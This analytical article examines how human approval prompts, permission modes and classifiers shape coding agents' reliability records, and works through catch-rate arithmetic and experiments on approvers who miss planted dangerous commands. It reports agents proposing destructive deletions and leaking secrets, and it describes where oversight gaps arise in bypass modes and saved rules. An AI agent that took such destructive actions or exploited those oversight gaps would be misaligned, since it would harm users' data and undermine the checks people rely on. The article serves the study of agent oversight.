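# What an AI coding agent's reliability record shows when humans approved its actions

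## Approval prompts, permission modes and what a reliability record counts

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools, such as file editors and a command line, in a loop. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot. People judge these agents by their track records, meaning how many tasks they finished and how often they deleted, overwrote or leaked something. Many of these records built up while a person approved or refused the agent's file edits and commands one at a time.

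Whether a person approved the agent's actions matters once somebody wants to let it work alone. An error that the person blocked did no damage, so a record that counts only damage leaves it out. The agent then looks more reliable than it would have been without approval, and how much more depends on how much the person checked and how well.

### How an agent acts on a computer

A language model only produces text, so it edits files and starts programs through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a particular tool with particular inputs. A separate program, the harness, carries out these requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the harness passes the user's task to the model, runs the tool call that comes back, returns the result and waits for the next call. A session can repeat this cycle hundreds of times. The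 commands run on the user's machine with the user's privileges, so an agent can in principle delete anything the user can.

Harnesses usually give the model two ways to access the file system: built-in tools and a shell tool. The harness implements the built-in tools for reading, writing and searching files, so it can check which file each call touches. The shell tool accepts any command line, and the harness can judge the command only by its text. A human reviewer has the same difficulty. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

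An approval gate holds a proposed action until a person or a program allows or refuses it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found approval at the moment of action in 15 of the 21 production agent systems it surveyed as of April 2026.

### One command through the gate

In an example of an approval prompt from Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, the agent has changed some code and needs to run the project's tests, so the model issues the shell command `npm test`. Before anyone sees the command, the harness checks it against the rules in the user's settings. It checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. The harness alone controls what runs, although instructions in the model's prompt affect what the model tries to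 do.

If no rule matches and the session's settings do not already cover the command, a prompt appears with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself and up to four answers. "Yes" runs the command, and the harness returns the output to the model. "Yes, and don't ask again" also runs it and saves a rule that lets commands beginning with `npm test` run without a prompt in every later session in that repository. "Yes, and switch to auto mode" approves the command and has a classifier, a second model, review actions in place of the user for the rest of the session.

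"No" stops the command. If the user typed a reason, the harness sends it to the model and the agent continues. Otherwise, the agent's turn normally ends and the user must decide what to do next. Of the four answers, one is a refusal and two reduce how many prompts the user sees later.

Code can also take the place of the person at the end of this chain. In Anthropic's kit for developers who build agents into their own programs, calls that the permission mode and allow rules don't settle go to a function that the developer has written. "Approved" in a log from such a program may mean that a person read the command or that code allowed it automatically.

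Now suppose the command would delete a directory that holds the only copy of some data. The user notices, rejects the command and explains why. The agent finds another way and finishes the task an hour later.

### What the record keeps and what it drops

In the agent's record, that hour counts as one finished task with no lost data. The attempted deletion was a harmful proposal, meaning an action the agent attempts that would do unauthorised damage if it ran. It may appear in the session's transcript, but a tally of successes and failures doesn't include it.

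An agent's supervised record, the count of its successes and failures while a person approved its actions, describes the agent together with its approver. For example, two agents might each work for a year under the same careful user. One never tries to delete anything it shouldn't, while the other tries about once a week and the user refuses every time. Their records can be identical, but if the user stops checking, the second agent will start deleting data within days while the first goes on as before.

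Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This high rate doesn't show that approvers contribute little. Most proposals are harmless, so users who refuse 3% of prompts might be stopping every harmful one or none of them. To find out, someone has to measure the share of harmful proposals that users refuse.

Some published reliability figures are accompanied by data on human interventions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Reporting both figures is better practice than giving the success rate alone. Staff still intervened more than three times in an average session at the end of the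 period, so the doubled success rate describes Claude Code working with Anthropic's engineers. Interventions may have fallen because the agent needed less correction, or because staff grew used to it and looked less closely. The rising success rate fits the first explanation better, though the second may also have contributed.

Records of damage are also incomplete. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026, and looked at whether users had noticed the harm. Where they could tell, 83% of users noticed at once, 10% found out later, and 8% remained unaware until, typically, a security researcher described the problem. Somebody has to notice harm before anybody can report it, so the true share of unnoticed damage is probably higher. A record that shows no damage can therefore include harmful proposals that a person refused and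 a few that ran without anyone knowing.

### Permission modes in Claude Code

The permission mode sets which actions run without asking the user, so it affects how many reach a person for approval. The table is based on Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* as of the start of December 2026.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Manual (`default` in settings files) | File reads inside the working directories, and a few other actions such as starting a subagent (a helper agent) | The user gets a prompt |
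| `acceptEdits` | Reads, file edits, and common file commands such as `mkdir`, `mv` and `cp` | The user gets a prompt |
| `plan` | Reads, plus commands that the classifier approves where auto mode is available | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| `auto` | Everything, with background safety checks | The classifier can block an action |
| `dontAsk` | File reads inside the working directories, and tools that the user approved in advance | The harness refuses, with few exceptions |
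| `bypassPermissions` | Everything | A short list of exceptions still applies |

Manual mode is what people usually mean when they speak of a human approving each action, but even in this mode some actions run without approval. Besides file reads, Anthropic lets a fixed set of read-only shell commands run without a prompt in every mode, with some exceptions for unusual forms. The set includes `ls`, `cat`, `grep` and the read-only forms of `git`. This is sensible, because a prompt for every directory listing would make the tool unusable, but reading can still cause harm. Leaked secrets such as passwords and access keys made up 17% of the harm in the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues classified.

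At the other end of the table, `bypassPermissions` (bypass mode from here on) removes nearly all review. Anthropic recommends it only for isolated containers and virtual machines. Some actions still do not run automatically, in this mode or any other:

- tools that match an ask rule the user has written, and external connectors that an organisation has set to ask;
- tools whose purpose is to put a question to the user;
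- `rm` and `rmdir` commands that the harness recognises as removing a critical path, and shell commands in which it cannot rule out a dangerous `rm`;
- actions that fall under the safeguards on messages between sessions;
- reads or writes outside the working directories, if the user has switched on the setting that blocks them.

Deny rules also apply in every mode, but much of this protection depends on rules and settings that somebody must first set up. If a user has written none, the main safeguard left in bypass mode is the check on catastrophic deletions, and the user can turn off the prompt for dangerous `rm` commands too. An agent in bypass mode could normally overwrite a configuration file or drop a database table without being blocked or needing approval.

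The default starting mode has also changed recently. It was Manual until 14 August 2026, when Anthropic began starting new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in auto mode, unless the user had already chosen a different default. The September 2026 version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still listed Manual as the starting mode for Enterprise plans and for scripts that call Claude Code without a terminal session. By December, recent versions of the software generally started interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode by default.

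A developer on a Pro plan who never changed the settings would thus have gone from a human approver to a classifier in mid-2026. If that developer now counts a year without accidents, the count combines time under human approval with time under the classifier. Changes of model during the year also complicate the count, but the change of approver is easier to overlook because the agent's name stays the same.

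### Defaults in other harnesses

Other major products require approval for different actions. By default, Codex works inside a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses a command can reach. According to OpenAI, the standard setting for local work lets Codex read files, edit them within the workspace and run routine local commands freely. Under the "on-request" approval policy, it requests approval only when it needs to go beyond those limits. A user with these settings has therefore not approved the edits within the workspace, which may be most of what the agent did.

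Cursor has moved further away from prompting for each action. According to its *Run Modes*, the company deprecated its "Ask Every Time" mode on 22 May 2026 and a week later shipped Auto-review as the recommended default. Under Auto-review, commands on an allowlist run immediately, other shell commands run in a sandbox where possible, and a classifier reviews the remaining calls. A person sees a prompt mainly when the classifier has blocked something and the agent still tries to proceed, or when a separate protection applies, such as the one against deleting files. Users who want the old behaviour can choose the Allowlist mode and leave the list empty. Cursor's cloud agents, which run on their own machines, never ask for approval.

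Gemini CLI is closer to Claude Code's Manual mode. By default, the agent asks before it writes a file or runs a shell command, according to Google's *Core concepts*. An "auto-edit" mode drops the prompts for file changes, and "YOLO" mode drops them all. Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026) reported that Google was moving individual developers and free users to a successor, Antigravity CLI, while organisations with the relevant licences kept Gemini CLI. The sample settings in Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* set tool permission to "request-review" and the sandbox to off.

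Copilot in the VS Code editor also requires human approval for some commands by default. Under this default, which Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* calls "Manual permissions", common read-only commands run automatically, while risky ones such as `rm` wait for confirmation. However, sessions that work in a separate worktree, a second checkout of the repository, always run with every tool call allowed.

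So "default settings, with a human in the loop" can mean a prompt for each file write (Gemini CLI), for actions that reach outside the workspace (Codex) or for any action a classifier has held back (Cursor). Anyone who compares the accident rates of two agents in different harnesses is therefore also comparing the harnesses' approval rules.

### How much of the record a person reviewed

Many users change the default permission settings, so the defaults don't show which prompts those users see. Anthropic published figures for June 2026, when Manual was still Claude Code's built-in default. Of active command-line users, 49.5% had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters, such as `Bash(python:*)`, which allows every command that starts with `python`. Since a Python program can delete files,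 send data over the network or start other programs, such a rule in practice permits everything. If both figures are shares of all active users, they add up to 48%, so nearly everyone who had written a rule had written one with no real limit. The share with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

In the same data, 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command at least once, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

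Anthropic published these numbers in an announcement that argued for replacing manual approval with its classifier, so it had a reason to portray manual approval as full of gaps. Still, counts of settings and sessions leave less room for interpretation than a judgement about safety would. Their main limitation is that they measure users and sessions, while a reliability record is made up of actions. A user with a Python rule still gets prompts for other commands, and may read them carefully. But sessions in bypass mode may well be longer than average, because nothing interrupts them, in which case they would contain more than a quarter of all actions. The share of actions that a person reviewed could therefore be some way above or below what the session figure suggests.

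Saved rules also reduce the share of actions that a human reviews as a project goes on. In a Codex prompt that Zhong and colleagues reproduce, the agent asked to run a long shell script that used the text-editing command `sed` to replace one word in one file. The user chose not to be asked again about `sed -i`, the form that changes files in place, so later edits of that kind needed no new approval. Wang and colleagues point out that such approvals only accumulate, because the products have no principled way to narrow them. In a six-month record, the reviewed actions will therefore tend to cluster near the start.

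More experienced users also relied more on full auto-approval. In the February 2026 study, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used it in roughly 20% of Claude Code sessions, and that by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Anthropic interpreted this as users steadily coming to trust the tool, but selection may explain part of the increase. The data covered only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so a user had to average around five sessions a day to reach 750 by the following February. People who use a tool that heavily may have been readier to automate it from the start.

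Users who auto-approve actions can still supervise the agent by stopping it when something looks wrong. In the same study, new users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, most often to correct it or to supply technical context that it lacked. Like a refusal, an interruption can prevent damage that would otherwise have counted in the reliability record. It is less protective than a refusal, though, because the action in progress may already have done harm by the time the user reacts.

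On Anthropic's public API, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. These figures are estimates because they rely on Claude's classifications. In a record that mixes easy and hard tasks, most of the reviewed actions may therefore come from the easy ones.

Reports of actual harm often involve actions that users reviewed inadequately or not at all. Of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed, 80 involved a user who had switched on automatic approval, and 31 involved a prompt that did not tell the user enough to decide. These reports show that a person can press "Yes" after reviewing very little. Because the sample includes only cases where something went wrong, it cannot be used to estimate how often unreviewed actions cause damage.

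Suppose a developer reports using a coding agent for half a year without losing data, "with a human approving everything". File reads never produced a prompt, and edits stopped producing them in the second week, when the developer switched to `acceptEdits`. Saved rules have allowed the test command since the first day and anything written in Python since the first month. Since August, a classifier has handled the rest. The developer remembers the prompts they answered, which may number a few hundred out of many thousands of actions.

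Such a record contains both actions that a person reviewed and actions that ran with nobody checking. The reviewed actions are weak evidence of how the agent would perform alone, because the count omits the proposals that the person refused. The unchecked actions are direct evidence, but users tend to drop the checks where they expect little to go wrong, and Anthropic tells them to use bypass mode only in isolated environments, so success there may not carry over to a production server. A record used to decide how much autonomy to give an agent must therefore show, for each action, whether a person answered a prompt, a saved rule or a classifier allowed it, or nothing reviewed it. It must also list the proposals that the approver refused and the runs that the user interrupted.

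## How approval removes errors from the record: the arithmetic

Three rates distinguish the agent's part in a supervised record from the approver's. The harmful-proposal rate, p, is the share of the agent's proposed actions that are harmful, whether or not they run. The catch rate, c, is the share of those harmful proposals that the approver refuses. The executed-harm rate, r, is the share of all proposed actions that are harmful and do run. Counting accidents in a supervised record gives r, but someone who plans to let the agent work alone needs to know p.

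### Executed harm and the removal factor

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and 50 of them are harmful, so p is 0.5%. An approver who catches 80% of harmful proposals refuses 40 and lets 10 through. The executed-harm rate is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. In general, a harmful action runs only if the agent proposes it and the approver misses it, so

r = p(1 − c)

If the user stops approving actions and nothing else changes, all 50 harmful actions run instead of 10. Harm rises fivefold. This ratio is the removal factor:

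removal factor = p / r = 1 / (1 − c)

Since p cancels out, the factor depends only on the approver's catch rate. The catch rates in the table are illustrative.

| Catch rate (c) | Harmful proposals that run, out of 100 | Removal factor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 |
| 80% | 20 | 5 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 |

The factor rises steeply when the catch rate is high. Raising the catch rate from 50% to 55% increases the factor from 2 to 2.2, but raising it from 90% to 95% doubles the factor from 10 to 20. A careful approver who is unsure of their catch rate by a few percentage points is therefore very unsure of how much harm will increase when they stop checking the agent's actions.

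Safety engineers use the same formula with different terms. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) consider a self-driving car with a separate monitor that can brake when the driving software makes a dangerous mistake. They calculate the accident rate by multiplying the rate at which the software creates hazards by one minus the monitor's catch rate, which they call "coverage" and define as the probability that the monitor detects and averts a hazard.

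The removal factor holds only if the agent proposes the same actions with or without a gate. In practice, a refusal can change what the agent tries next. When the gate is removed, harm will rise by more than the factor if one unblocked mistake leads to others, and by less if refusals had been pushing the agent into risky workarounds.

Dangerous-capability testing relies on a similar assumption. Evaluators start an agent at successive milestones of a harmful task and record whether it passes any of them. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what an evaluator can conclude when the agent fails every time. The conclusion applies to deployment only if, whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of passing each milestone is never higher in deployment than in the test. They call this the transport assumption and note that the tests do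 not check it.

Their calculations also show that the limit on attempts depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. With ten recorded failures at each of four milestones, the risk of completing the task is at or below 1%, at 97.5% confidence, for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is 10 attempts. A coding agent usually keeps its progress after a refusal, because the files it has already edited stay edited.

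### What a clean record can rule out

Many of the records that people rely on contain no accidents. The observed r is then zero, and multiplying it by a removal factor still gives zero. A clean record can nevertheless put an upper limit on the rate of harm, which statisticians usually calculate with the rule of three: if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

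The rule of three follows from the chance that n actions in a row do no harm, which is (1 − r)ⁿ if each action does harm with probability r. The upper limit is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, this is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, gives exact limits of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50, compared with 15% and 6% under the rule. With thousands of trials, the difference is negligible.

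Ten thousand supervised actions without harm therefore put r below 0.03%. This limit applies to the agent and the approver together. Dividing it by 1 − c gives the limit for the agent alone. If the approver caught 80% of harmful proposals, the limit on p is 0.15%. At these limits, the next 10,000 actions would include an average of 3 harmful ones with approval and 15 without it.

Reducing the action count instead can be easier. Each harmful proposal had only a 1 − c chance of causing visible damage, so n supervised actions provide as much evidence about the agent as n(1 − c) unsupervised ones. The record's effective exposure is n(1 − c). At a catch rate of 80%, 10,000 supervised actions have an effective exposure of 2,000, and 3/2,000 is again 0.15%.

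The more careful the approver was, the less a clean record shows about the agent. If the approver caught half of the harmful proposals, 10,000 clean actions are as much evidence as 5,000 without an approver, and they put p below 0.06%. If the approver caught 99%, they are only as much evidence as 100, and p could be as high as 3%. If the approver caught every harmful proposal, the record would have stayed clean whatever the agent proposed. So when someone has checked every command for a year and nothing has gone wrong, that is good evidence that checking worked but a poor reason to stop checking.

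Someone using a clean record to infer how the agent would do alone should, to be cautious, assume that the approver misses few errors, which is the opposite of the cautious assumption when judging whether supervised work is safe. If the catch rate might be anywhere between 80% and 95%, the cautious figure for this inference is 95%. Using 95% rather than 80% cuts the effective exposure of 10,000 actions from 2,000 to 500 and raises the limit on p from 0.15% to 0.6%.

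### Problems with counting clean actions

The rule of three requires independent trials, and *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated through shared setups, operators or continuous operation. Actions in a coding session share a task, a repository and any early misunderstanding by the model. Suppose 10,000 actions came from 100 sessions, and an agent that makes one error in a session tends to make many. The record is then closer to 100 trials than to 10,000, and it shows only that fewer than about 3% of supervised sessions include harm.

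Harm also enters the record only if somebody notices it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from a report of zero events. If users notice a share d of the damage a coding agent does, the effective exposure is n(1 − c)d. If they notice 90%, the 2,000 actions in the example become 1,800. This correction is small compared with the one for approval, but it is much larger for leaked secrets or subtle corruption, which may stay hidden for months.

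The limit is also unreliable if people restart the count after each accident, because a team that waits for 3,000 clean actions in a row will eventually see such a run from almost any agent. Checking the limit every day is fine if the record has been clean since the agent's first action. An agent with harm rate r has only about a 5% chance of getting through its first 3/r actions without harm, however often the team checks.

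*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for checking repeatedly as the record grows, including after failures. The method estimates the probability that the next session will contain a kind of failure not seen before. Its upper limit on that probability remains valid after every session, so a developer can keep checking and stop testing once the limit is low enough. On SWE-Chat, a dataset of real coding-agent sessions, this limit was tighter than a standard one that is valid only for a single check at a sample size chosen in advance.

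The method can reveal only what the record contains. If an approver blocked every instance of some kind of failure and the log omitted the refusals, that kind of failure would look new once approval ended, even though it was avoidable because the approver had already seen it.

An upper limit is also easy to mistake for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using 95% limits to be conservative can backfire when people use them in later calculations. For example, an agent with 10,000 clean actions has a limit of 0.03%, and a newer one with 1,000 has a limit of 0.3%. The newer agent looks ten times worse only because its record is shorter. The paper recommends stating a prior belief about the rate and combining it with the data. For a coding agent, that belief might come from the previous version of the same model.

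### Counting refusals as well as damage

Session transcripts often still contain the information that a count of damage loses. If the log keeps every refused proposal and somebody correctly labels the harmful ones, the count can include harmful proposals whether or not they ran. Dividing their number by n estimates p without needing the catch rate. Ten thousand actions with no damage and no harmful refusals put p below 0.03%, the same limit as for 10,000 unsupervised actions, so logging recovers the whole fivefold loss.

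If the log shows three refusals of harmful proposals and no damage, the best estimate of p is 0.03%, with an upper 95% limit of about 0.08%. That limit is about half the 0.15% obtained from outcomes alone at an assumed catch rate of 80%, even though the log includes three harmful proposals and the outcome count includes no damage. Getting a usable estimate of c takes a much longer log, because an approver who catches only 37% of harmful proposals still has a 5% chance of catching three out of three.

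The estimate of p depends on how refusals are labelled. Suppose a user answers 10,000 prompts and refuses 500 of them. Then p would be 5% if every refused command were counted as harmful, and zero if none were. But people also refuse harmless commands because the command is slow or pointless, or because they have changed their mind about the task. To tell these refusals from refusals of harmful commands, a labeller needs the command, the state of the files at the time and preferably the user's reason.

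Partial labelling still helps. If the labeller recognises a share s of the refused actions that would have caused harm, the effective exposure becomes n(1 − c + cs). With a catch rate of 80% and half of those actions recognised, 10,000 actions count as 6,000, three times as many as with no labels. If the labeller marks harmless refused actions as harmful, the agent looks worse than it is.

Approved actions need some checking too. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, points out that a record of accept and reject decisions provides no evidence that the reviewer could tell good work from bad. The log entry for an artefact is the same whether the reviewer examined it carefully or accepted it without looking closely. Harmful actions that the approver missed and whose damage nobody noticed are therefore recorded as ordinary approvals, and a labeller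 who reads only the refusals will underestimate p.

Reading thousands of approved actions by hand takes a long time. Li and colleagues extend their method so that a quick but imperfect labeller, such as a language model, can make some of the judgements. This reduces the number of sessions that need a reliable label while keeping the statistical guarantee. A team with a long log could divide the work similarly, although the people who provide the reliable labels would have to judge the proposals as well as the results.

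### When some errors are easier to catch than others

A single catch rate is a simplification. A user who would refuse to delete a data directory may well miss a wrong condition in a 300-line edit. Suppose that actions fall into types, and that type i makes up a share wᵢ of all actions, with its own harmful-proposal rate pᵢ and catch rate cᵢ. Adding over the types gives

p = Σ wᵢpᵢ and r = Σ wᵢpᵢ(1 − cᵢ)

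The removal factor is still p/r. The overall catch rate is now the average of the cᵢ weighted by wᵢpᵢ, the number of harmful proposals of type i that the agent makes. An approver's skill at spotting errors that the agent never makes therefore does not affect the result.

For example, if an approver catches 90% of harmful commands and 10% of harmful edits, the removal factor is 10 when all the agent's harmful proposals are commands, 1.1 when they are all edits, and 2 when they are split evenly. The factor is large when the approver is good at catching the kinds of errors the agent makes, and small when the approver tends to miss them. A small factor is not evidence that the agent is reliable, since it can also mean that most of the harm got through despite the approver.

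*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) studies this problem in breast-cancer screening, where a program marks suspicious features on an X-ray and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient. In one of its models, the reader and the program search for features separately. The probability that both miss a feature is then the product of their miss rates plus a covariance. The covariance is positive if X-rays that are hard for the program also tend to be hard for the reader, and negative if each tends to do well on the X-rays the other finds hard.

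They also work through an example with hypothetical figures of a realistic size. Readers using the program miss 14.3% of easy cancers and 60.5% of difficult ones. The overall miss rate is 23.5% in a trial where 20% of the cancers are difficult, and 18.9% in ordinary screening, where 10% are. The rates differ only because the mix of cases does. In the same way, a catch rate measured on one mix of coding tasks will be wrong for another mix if the approver is better at some types of task than at others.

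The group had also been working on software that checks software. For critical systems, engineers sometimes build several versions of a program so that one can cover for another's faults. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini review this approach in *Modelling software design diversity* and conclude that it probably improves reliability, but that it is difficult to work out by how much. Neither experiment nor theory supports the assumption that the versions fail independently, which would make the calculation easy.

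Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, extended the analysis to a main program with a checker, which is closer to an agent with an approver. In the notation used here, their result is

r = p(1 − c̄) − cov(pᵢ, cᵢ)

where c̄ is the catch rate averaged over all actions, harmless ones included. If the approver catches most where the agent errs most, the covariance is positive and less harm runs than the simple product would suggest. If the approver is weakest where the agent errs most, more harm runs. Because the sign is unknown in advance, leaving the term out doesn't even give a cautious estimate. Popov and Strigini conclude that a catch rate belongs to a particular checker and a particular program together, and has no meaning for the checker alone.

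Coding agents and the people who approve their actions probably share some blind spots. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers trust an agent's plan to match what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes unit tests. When the agent wrote both the plan and the tests, a misunderstanding of the task can make the plan, code and tests wrong in the same way, and the reviewer has nothing independent to compare them with.

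Approvers may not know which types of error they tend to miss. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes silently defective. They were often highly confident while missing the silent defects, partly because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed them. Asking approvers how well they catch each type of error is therefore unlikely to give good values for cᵢ.

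Replacing the human approver with a model doesn't remove the dependence. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' mistakes tend to become more similar as the models become more capable, even after adjusting for accuracy.

### Edits and deletions

Types of action also differ in how much damage they can do. Suppose an agent proposes 9,900 file edits and 100 deletions. 0.1% of the edits are harmful, and the approver catches 20% of those. 2% of the deletions are harmful, and the approver catches 90% of those, because a deletion is short and looks dangerous. A harmful edit does one unit of damage, say ten minutes of repair work, and a harmful deletion does 1,000 units.

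| | Edits | Deletions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed actions | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Harmful proposals | 9.9 | 2 | 11.9 |
| Harmful actions that run with approval | 7.92 | 0.2 | 8.12 |
| Loss with approval | 7.92 | 200 | 207.92 |
| Loss without approval | 9.9 | 2,000 | 2,009.9 |

Removing approval raises the number of harmful actions from 8.12 to 11.9, a factor of about 1.5, but it raises the loss by a factor of about 9.7. The factors differ because most of the harmful actions are bad edits, which the approver rarely caught, while almost all the loss comes from bad deletions, which the approver nearly always caught. If a bad deletion did only 10 times as much damage as a bad edit, the loss would rise by a factor of 3, and at 100 times it would rise by a factor of 7.5. The factor can't exceed 10, which is the increase for deletions alone.

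The developer in this example would probably remember the agent as reliable. On average, the record contains about eight bad edits, and it has an 82% chance of containing no bad deletion. If the agent then carried out the same mix of 10,000 actions without approval, it would have an 87% chance of making at least one bad deletion. The developer would get little warning of this from the approver's average catch rate over all the actions, which is just under 21% and suggests a removal factor of 1.3.

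The length of the record is also misleading, because only 100 of its 10,000 actions are deletions. At a catch rate of 90%, those deletions have an effective exposure of 10. If none of them did harm, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the harmful-proposal rate for deletions at 30%. A clean record of this size could support letting the agent edit files unsupervised, but it would give almost no support for letting it delete them.

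*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several rule-of-three limits into an overall estimate compounds their pessimism. If every edit and deletion in the example had been harmless, the separate limits on r would be 3/9,900 and 3/100. Weighting each by its share of the actions and adding them gives 0.06%, twice the limit calculated from the pooled record. With ten types of action, the sum would be ten times the pooled limit. Separate limits are useful for deciding which types of action to release from approval, but the pooled limit is better for estimating the overall frequency of harm, provided that the mix of actions stays the same.

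### A new agent changes the catch rate

The catch rate depends on which errors the agent makes, so it can change when the agent does. Two agents that are about equally good alone may also need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an evaluation called READY in which two systems working alone differed by 0.3 percentage points in accuracy. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The first needed about a third more review, but the two systems' results would look the same, whether supervised or alone.

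Terrosi and colleagues tested what happens to a monitor when the system it watches improves. They trained driving software in a simulator, saved five versions at different stages of training, and ran each through 2,400 scenarios. They then replayed the recorded trips with the monitor switched on, so the software did the same things with or without the monitor until the monitor braked. The same-proposals assumption is therefore true by design.

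Between the second and fifth versions, in the default traffic conditions, the software's crash rate without the monitor fell from 0.50 to 0.29 per kilometre. The monitor's coverage also fell, from 76% to 57%, because the crashes that the newer version still caused were harder to prevent. With the monitor on, the crash rate rose slightly, from 0.120 to 0.125. Someone who assumed that coverage had stayed the same would have underestimated the newer version's supervised crash rate by 39%, averaged over all traffic conditions.

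The removal factor in the default conditions dropped from 4.2 to 2.3. A tester who multiplied the newer version's supervised crash rate by the old factor would have predicted 0.52 crashes per kilometre without the monitor, but the true figure was 0.29. Using an outdated catch rate can lead testers to overestimate how safe a system is with its monitor and to underestimate how safe it is without it.

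The simulated car still crashed far more often than any real one, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. Something similar could easily happen with coding agents. A user's catch rate could fall if a newer model stops proposing the crude deletions that any user would refuse but still makes subtle mistakes in edits. It could rise if the new model makes fewer subtle mistakes but takes bolder actions. A user who measured their catch rate with last year's model would need to measure it again before applying it to this year's record.

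## How many dangerous actions human approvers catch

Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which proposals were harmful and how many of those the approver refused. Usage data rarely include both, so the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted harmful proposals or defects. Average catch rates in these experiments range from about 5% to about 60%, depending on who was reviewing, what they were reviewing and, in one experiment, how many prompts they had already answered.

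### One planted command in each of 1,053 sessions

The largest of these experiments appeared in August 2026. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

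Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. In a sample of this size, chance would shift that figure by only about two percentage points either way. About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

If all users approved commands the way these testers did, dropping approval would multiply executed harm by a removal factor of 1.16 overall, 1.20 early in a session and 1.05 after 50 prompts. The testers' inattention would also make a supervised record more informative about the agent. At a catch rate of 13.6%, 10,000 supervised actions have an effective exposure of 8,640, so a clean record would be nearly as informative as one gathered without human approval.

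The setting may have made the testers less careful than they would be at work. They were not in their own codebases, so they would have lost nothing if the agent deleted a directory. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and three said they pay less attention to permission requests when the agent runs in a controlled environment. In the survey that followed, 31% of the 107 people who answered the permission questions said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care.

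The planted commands were probably easier to spot than many real ones. They were clearly dangerous, and they may not have fitted the task, because each replaced an unrelated prompt. Real agents often do damage while pursuing the user's goal. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote server and tried to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Having just asked for a clean-up, a user might well approve the deletion even when reading prompts carefully.

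Each tester saw only one planted command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people. Anthropic did not report how the vendor chose the command's position in the session. If the vendor chose it at random, the drop shows how answering many prompts affects an approver. If the position depended on how the session went, testers who clicked quickly would have reached 50 prompts more often, and part of the drop would reflect differences between the testers.

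Anthropic published this result in the same announcement as its figures on user settings, and it has the same commercial interest in both. It also chose the commands and the experimental setting, and did not list the commands. The experiment is strong evidence that large numbers of people can approve an obviously dangerous command, but much weaker evidence that 13.6% is the right figure for developers working on their own systems.

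### Approval rates and intervention counts

Anthropic took the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts as a sign that many users click without reading. That may be true, but the percentage can't show it. Suppose that a share p of the prompts is harmful, and that users refuse a share c of the harmful prompts and a share f of the harmless ones. Then

refusal rate = pc + (1 − p)f

When p, the share of prompts that are harmful, is small, most refusals are of harmless commands. Suppose users see 10,000 prompts, 50 of them harmful, and refuse 300. If they caught all 50 harmful commands, they also refused 250 harmless ones, so f, the share of harmless commands refused, is 2.5%. If they caught only 13.6% of the harmful commands, or about 7, they refused about 293 harmless ones, and f is 2.9%. The approval rate is 97% in both cases, even though the catch rate differs by a factor of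 about seven.

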